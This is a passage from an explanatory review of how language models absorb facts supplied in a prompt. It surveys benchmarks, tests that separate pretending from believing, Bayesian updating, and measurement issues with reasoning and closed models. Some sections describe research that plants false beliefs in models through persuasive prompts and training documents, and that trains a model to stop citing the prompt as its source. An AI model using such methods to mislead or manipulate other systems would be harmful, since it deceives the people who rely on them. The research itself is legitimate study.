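| Another name for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 100 | 100 | 100 |
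| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is unchanged | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |

The right answer to the questions about indirect descriptions and other names is the new name, which is in the prompt. A model could pass by repeating it, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The questions about the new answer are harder to pass by repetition, because the model has to recall Carminowe's profession and connect it with Prince. GPT-3 scored 83 to 100 per cent on these, which is good evidence that even a model from 2022 could combine a fact from the prompt with one it had already learned.

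In a sample of 100 questions about logical implications, GPT-3 gave a reply such as "unknown" in 49 per cent of cases, so the low scores on these questions don't mean that the model kept its old beliefs. Cohen and colleagues also counted only facts that the model repeated correctly and test questions that it had answered correctly beforehand. Each prompt began with "Imagine that", so the benchmark measures how well the model reasons from something it has been asked to imagine.

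#### Longer chains of reasoning

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, used real updates instead of invented ones. They broke each of 1,500 problems into the facts needed to solve it. For example, working out where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born requires knowing who the prime minister is. They asked the model about each fact ten times to find out which ones it lacked, then gave it the missing facts along with the problem. They counted a problem as fully solved only if the answer was right and the written reasoning contained every necessary fact.

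| Model | Wikipedia questions, without → with the facts | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

The gains on Wikipedia questions are very large for Qwen and GPT, but the missing facts can include the last link in the chain, which gives the answer. Results on programming problems hardly improved. Even o4-mini, a reasoning model that used all the necessary facts in 77 per cent of programming problems, fully solved only 40.6 per cent. Knowing how a function works is only part of writing a correct program, so a failed consequence test doesn't prove that the model rejected or ignored the fact.

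A right answer doesn't prove that the model used the fact either. With the facts supplied, Llama-3.2 3B answered 23.3 per cent of the Wikipedia questions correctly, but its reasoning contained all the necessary facts in only 7.8 per cent. Feng and colleagues explain that a model can start from the wrong person, such as a former president, and still be right if that person shares the relevant attribute with the right one. A good consequence question should therefore have different answers under the old fact and the new one.

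#### Premises that contradict the model's knowledge

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking to assume a causal link, then asked them whether one event causes another. Accuracy was 90 per cent or higher when the assumption matched what the models knew, and 60 to 75 per cent when it added something new. When the assumption contradicted what they knew, accuracy fell to around 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

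This probably understates what the models can do. In one example, the model must say whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth, assuming that excessive rain makes deserts expand. The prompt also invites the model to extrapolate beyond the given context, so it is unclear how much real-world knowledge the model should set aside. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In a separate experiment, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial network of facts and then on questions with altered premises. The models first learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise. Repeating the name was enough to answer questions like "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", which appear to need two steps of reasoning, but it would not work for "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?", because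 the answer isn't in the question.

The river question for Poland meets this requirement, but a model could take in the claim that London is Poland's capital and still not answer "the Thames". The claim leaves unclear whether London has moved, Poland has expanded, or Poland has its own London. Real updates, such as a new prime minister, usually have clearer consequences.

### Answers that should stay the same

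A model that has accepted a claim about Poland should still name Santiago as the capital of Chile. Like Niu and colleagues' questions about other countries, this specificity test shows whether the model is merely repeating text from the prompt. It also shows whether the model applies the new fact too widely.

After the extra training, the small transformers that Yamin and colleagues trained could use a premise but never became good at ignoring an irrelevant one, such as New York being in Canada in a question about the Eiffel Tower. Mixing similar questions into the original training brought performance on both relevant and irrelevant premises close to 100 per cent, so the failure came from the training rather than a limit of transformers. GPT-5 Thinking was nearly perfect with irrelevant premises.

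In RippleEdits, GPT-3 answered every unrelated question correctly before the new fact was added to the prompt. Its later score of 83.8 per cent for popular subjects means that it no longer answered about a sixth of these questions correctly. In some of these cases, it may have refused to guess about an imaginary world.

To test selectivity, Feng and colleagues gave each model the missing facts for 500 questions at once. Qwen-3 1.7B's score on Wikipedia questions fell from 83.6 to 22.2 per cent, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8 per cent. The small model could evidently use a fact when given only a few, but often couldn't find the right one in a long list.

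### Pretending and believing

Passing all the tests so far would rule out echoing and completing, but not pretence. An actor playing a Polish minister in a story where London is the capital of Poland can describe walking along the Thames to parliament without believing that London is Poland's capital.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a higher score from a fact that has been taken in, using added challenges. They gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. For each fact, they had another model write 20 highly persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. They compared these prompts with training the model on thousands of documents that assume the fact is true.

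Llama used the prompted facts when it wrote code for an oven, discussed kitchen safety or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. It followed most of them about as readily as the facts from training, even when the task was several steps removed from the original claim. But it often abandoned the prompted facts when a second model argued against them, or when instructions told it to answer from common sense. In both cases, it mostly kept to the facts from training unless they were blatantly false.

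This is good evidence that consequence tests can't establish belief, but a model dropping a claim when challenged doesn't prove that its earlier acceptance was pretence. The challenge is itself new information, and a sensible reader who had accepted a claim from one document might drop it after hearing a good argument against it. In one test, the instructions even told the model that someone had trained it on something false.

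Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a stricter standard. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9 per cent of the time. When it acted on a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

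Naming a source doesn't necessarily imply doubt, however. Someone who says that Spain won the World Cup "according to the newspaper" normally believes it. The model's internal activity is more informative. Using the Jacobian lens, Sutradhar and Roger found words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the model's middle layers far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The model was processing answers that another model had written, but the results were similar when it only read the prompt.

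They then trained the model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. For new facts stated in the same part of the prompt, the belief rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent, and the words for falsehood appeared no more often than with true facts. How a model treats a prompt therefore depends partly on its training. The trained model still gave up the false facts when challenged more often than models trained on one particular fact. A further round of training rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this makes the belief rate harder to trust.

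### When the model keeps its own answer

A model may read a claim, find it unreliable and keep its original answer, as Claude Opus 4.5 apparently did with the fabricated search results, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. Good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be right.

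Bayes' rule shows why good use of evidence can leave the top answer unchanged:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)]

Suppose a model initially assigns London a probability 1,000 times lower than Warsaw's of being the capital of Poland. The prompt then adds a statement that is 99 times more likely to appear if London is the capital than if Warsaw is. London's odds should rise from 1:1,000 to about 1:10, a probability of about 9 per cent. The model should still answer Warsaw, although London's log-odds have risen by 4.6.

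Models don't reliably update by the right amount. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without reasoning updated probabilities inaccurately, which lowered their success on two kinds of task by at least 30 per cent compared with ideal updating. With reasoning, the gap was much smaller, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal on one measure of task performance. In *Task Matters*, repeating a passage increased models' reliance on it more than adding reasons did, whereas a reader weighing evidence would normally respond more to the reasons.

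Changing the claim's source can show whether a model that still answers "Warsaw" has taken the claim into account. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) presents the same information either as something the model has learned or as something that someone said, and compares how far the model's probabilities move. If the probability of "London" rises more when the claim comes from an official gazette than when it comes from a rumour, the model has processed both the claim and its source, even if "Warsaw" remains the top answer each time. A simpler check is to ask the model which capital the text gives. If it answers "London", it has processed the sentence, but this doesn't show whether it used the sentence when answering the original question.

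### Reasoning, long answers and closed models

These tests are harder to apply to a model that writes out its reasoning first. Its final answer depends on that text as well as on the prompt. If r stands for a reasoning text, the probability of answer a is an average over all the texts the model might have written:

p(a | c, q) = Σ p(r | c, q) × p(a | c, q, r)

Suppose 30 out of 100 reasoning texts conclude that the answer is London, and the model then gives London a probability of 0.99. After the other 70, it gives London 0.01. The overall probability is about 0.30, but a measurement from any single run would be either 0.99 or 0.01, because the logit after the reasoning mostly reflects the conclusion the model has already written down. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a model's beliefs, which may differ between two runs with the same starting text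 because the reasoning differed.

Researchers can sample many reasoning texts and average the results, or compare the texts written with and without the supplied fact. They can also score the answer without letting the model reason, but these models normally reason first. The reasoning text may also omit facts the model used. When Feng and colleagues let Qwen-3 1.7B think at length about mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 57.6 to 75.6 per cent, but the share of solutions whose reasoning contained all the necessary facts fell from 66.8 to 19.3 per cent.

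A long answer has no single token that shows whether the model accepted the fact. In the program for an oven, the false baking temperature may appear as one number among hundreds of lines. An experimenter can score that number, but only given the lines before it, which may already have determined which temperature the model writes. Slocum and colleagues, as well as Sutradhar and Roger, used another language model to judge the whole response. This covers more kinds of behaviour, but the judgement is less precise than a score and may be wrong.

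Many companies let outsiders use their models without giving them access to the parameters. Some interfaces return log-probabilities for a short list of likely tokens, and others return none. If both London and Warsaw are on the list, researchers can calculate the exact logit difference. If London is missing, its probability can't be higher than that of the last token listed, but it could be far lower.

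Without log-probabilities, researchers have to count sampled answers, which hides small changes. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, for example, an irrelevant fact raised a word's average probability from 0.008 to 0.25 per cent. In 1,000 samples, the word's expected count would rise from about 0.1 to 2.5. Jeripity Venkata scored Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the text of one answer per prompt, so those results show which answer each model gave, but not how probable the other answer was.

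Most of the evidence from logits and internal components comes from open models, usually with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the figures don't transfer directly to the largest systems. For example, running the denial test on Pythia-160M alone would wrongly suggest that models in general disregard the word "not". Post-training also changes how models treat a claim in the prompt, sometimes in opposite directions. The tests carry over more easily than the figures, because anyone who can send prompts to a closed model can deny the claim, reword the question, ask about consequences and check unrelated facts. However, usually only the company that built the model can look inside it for the cause of the results.
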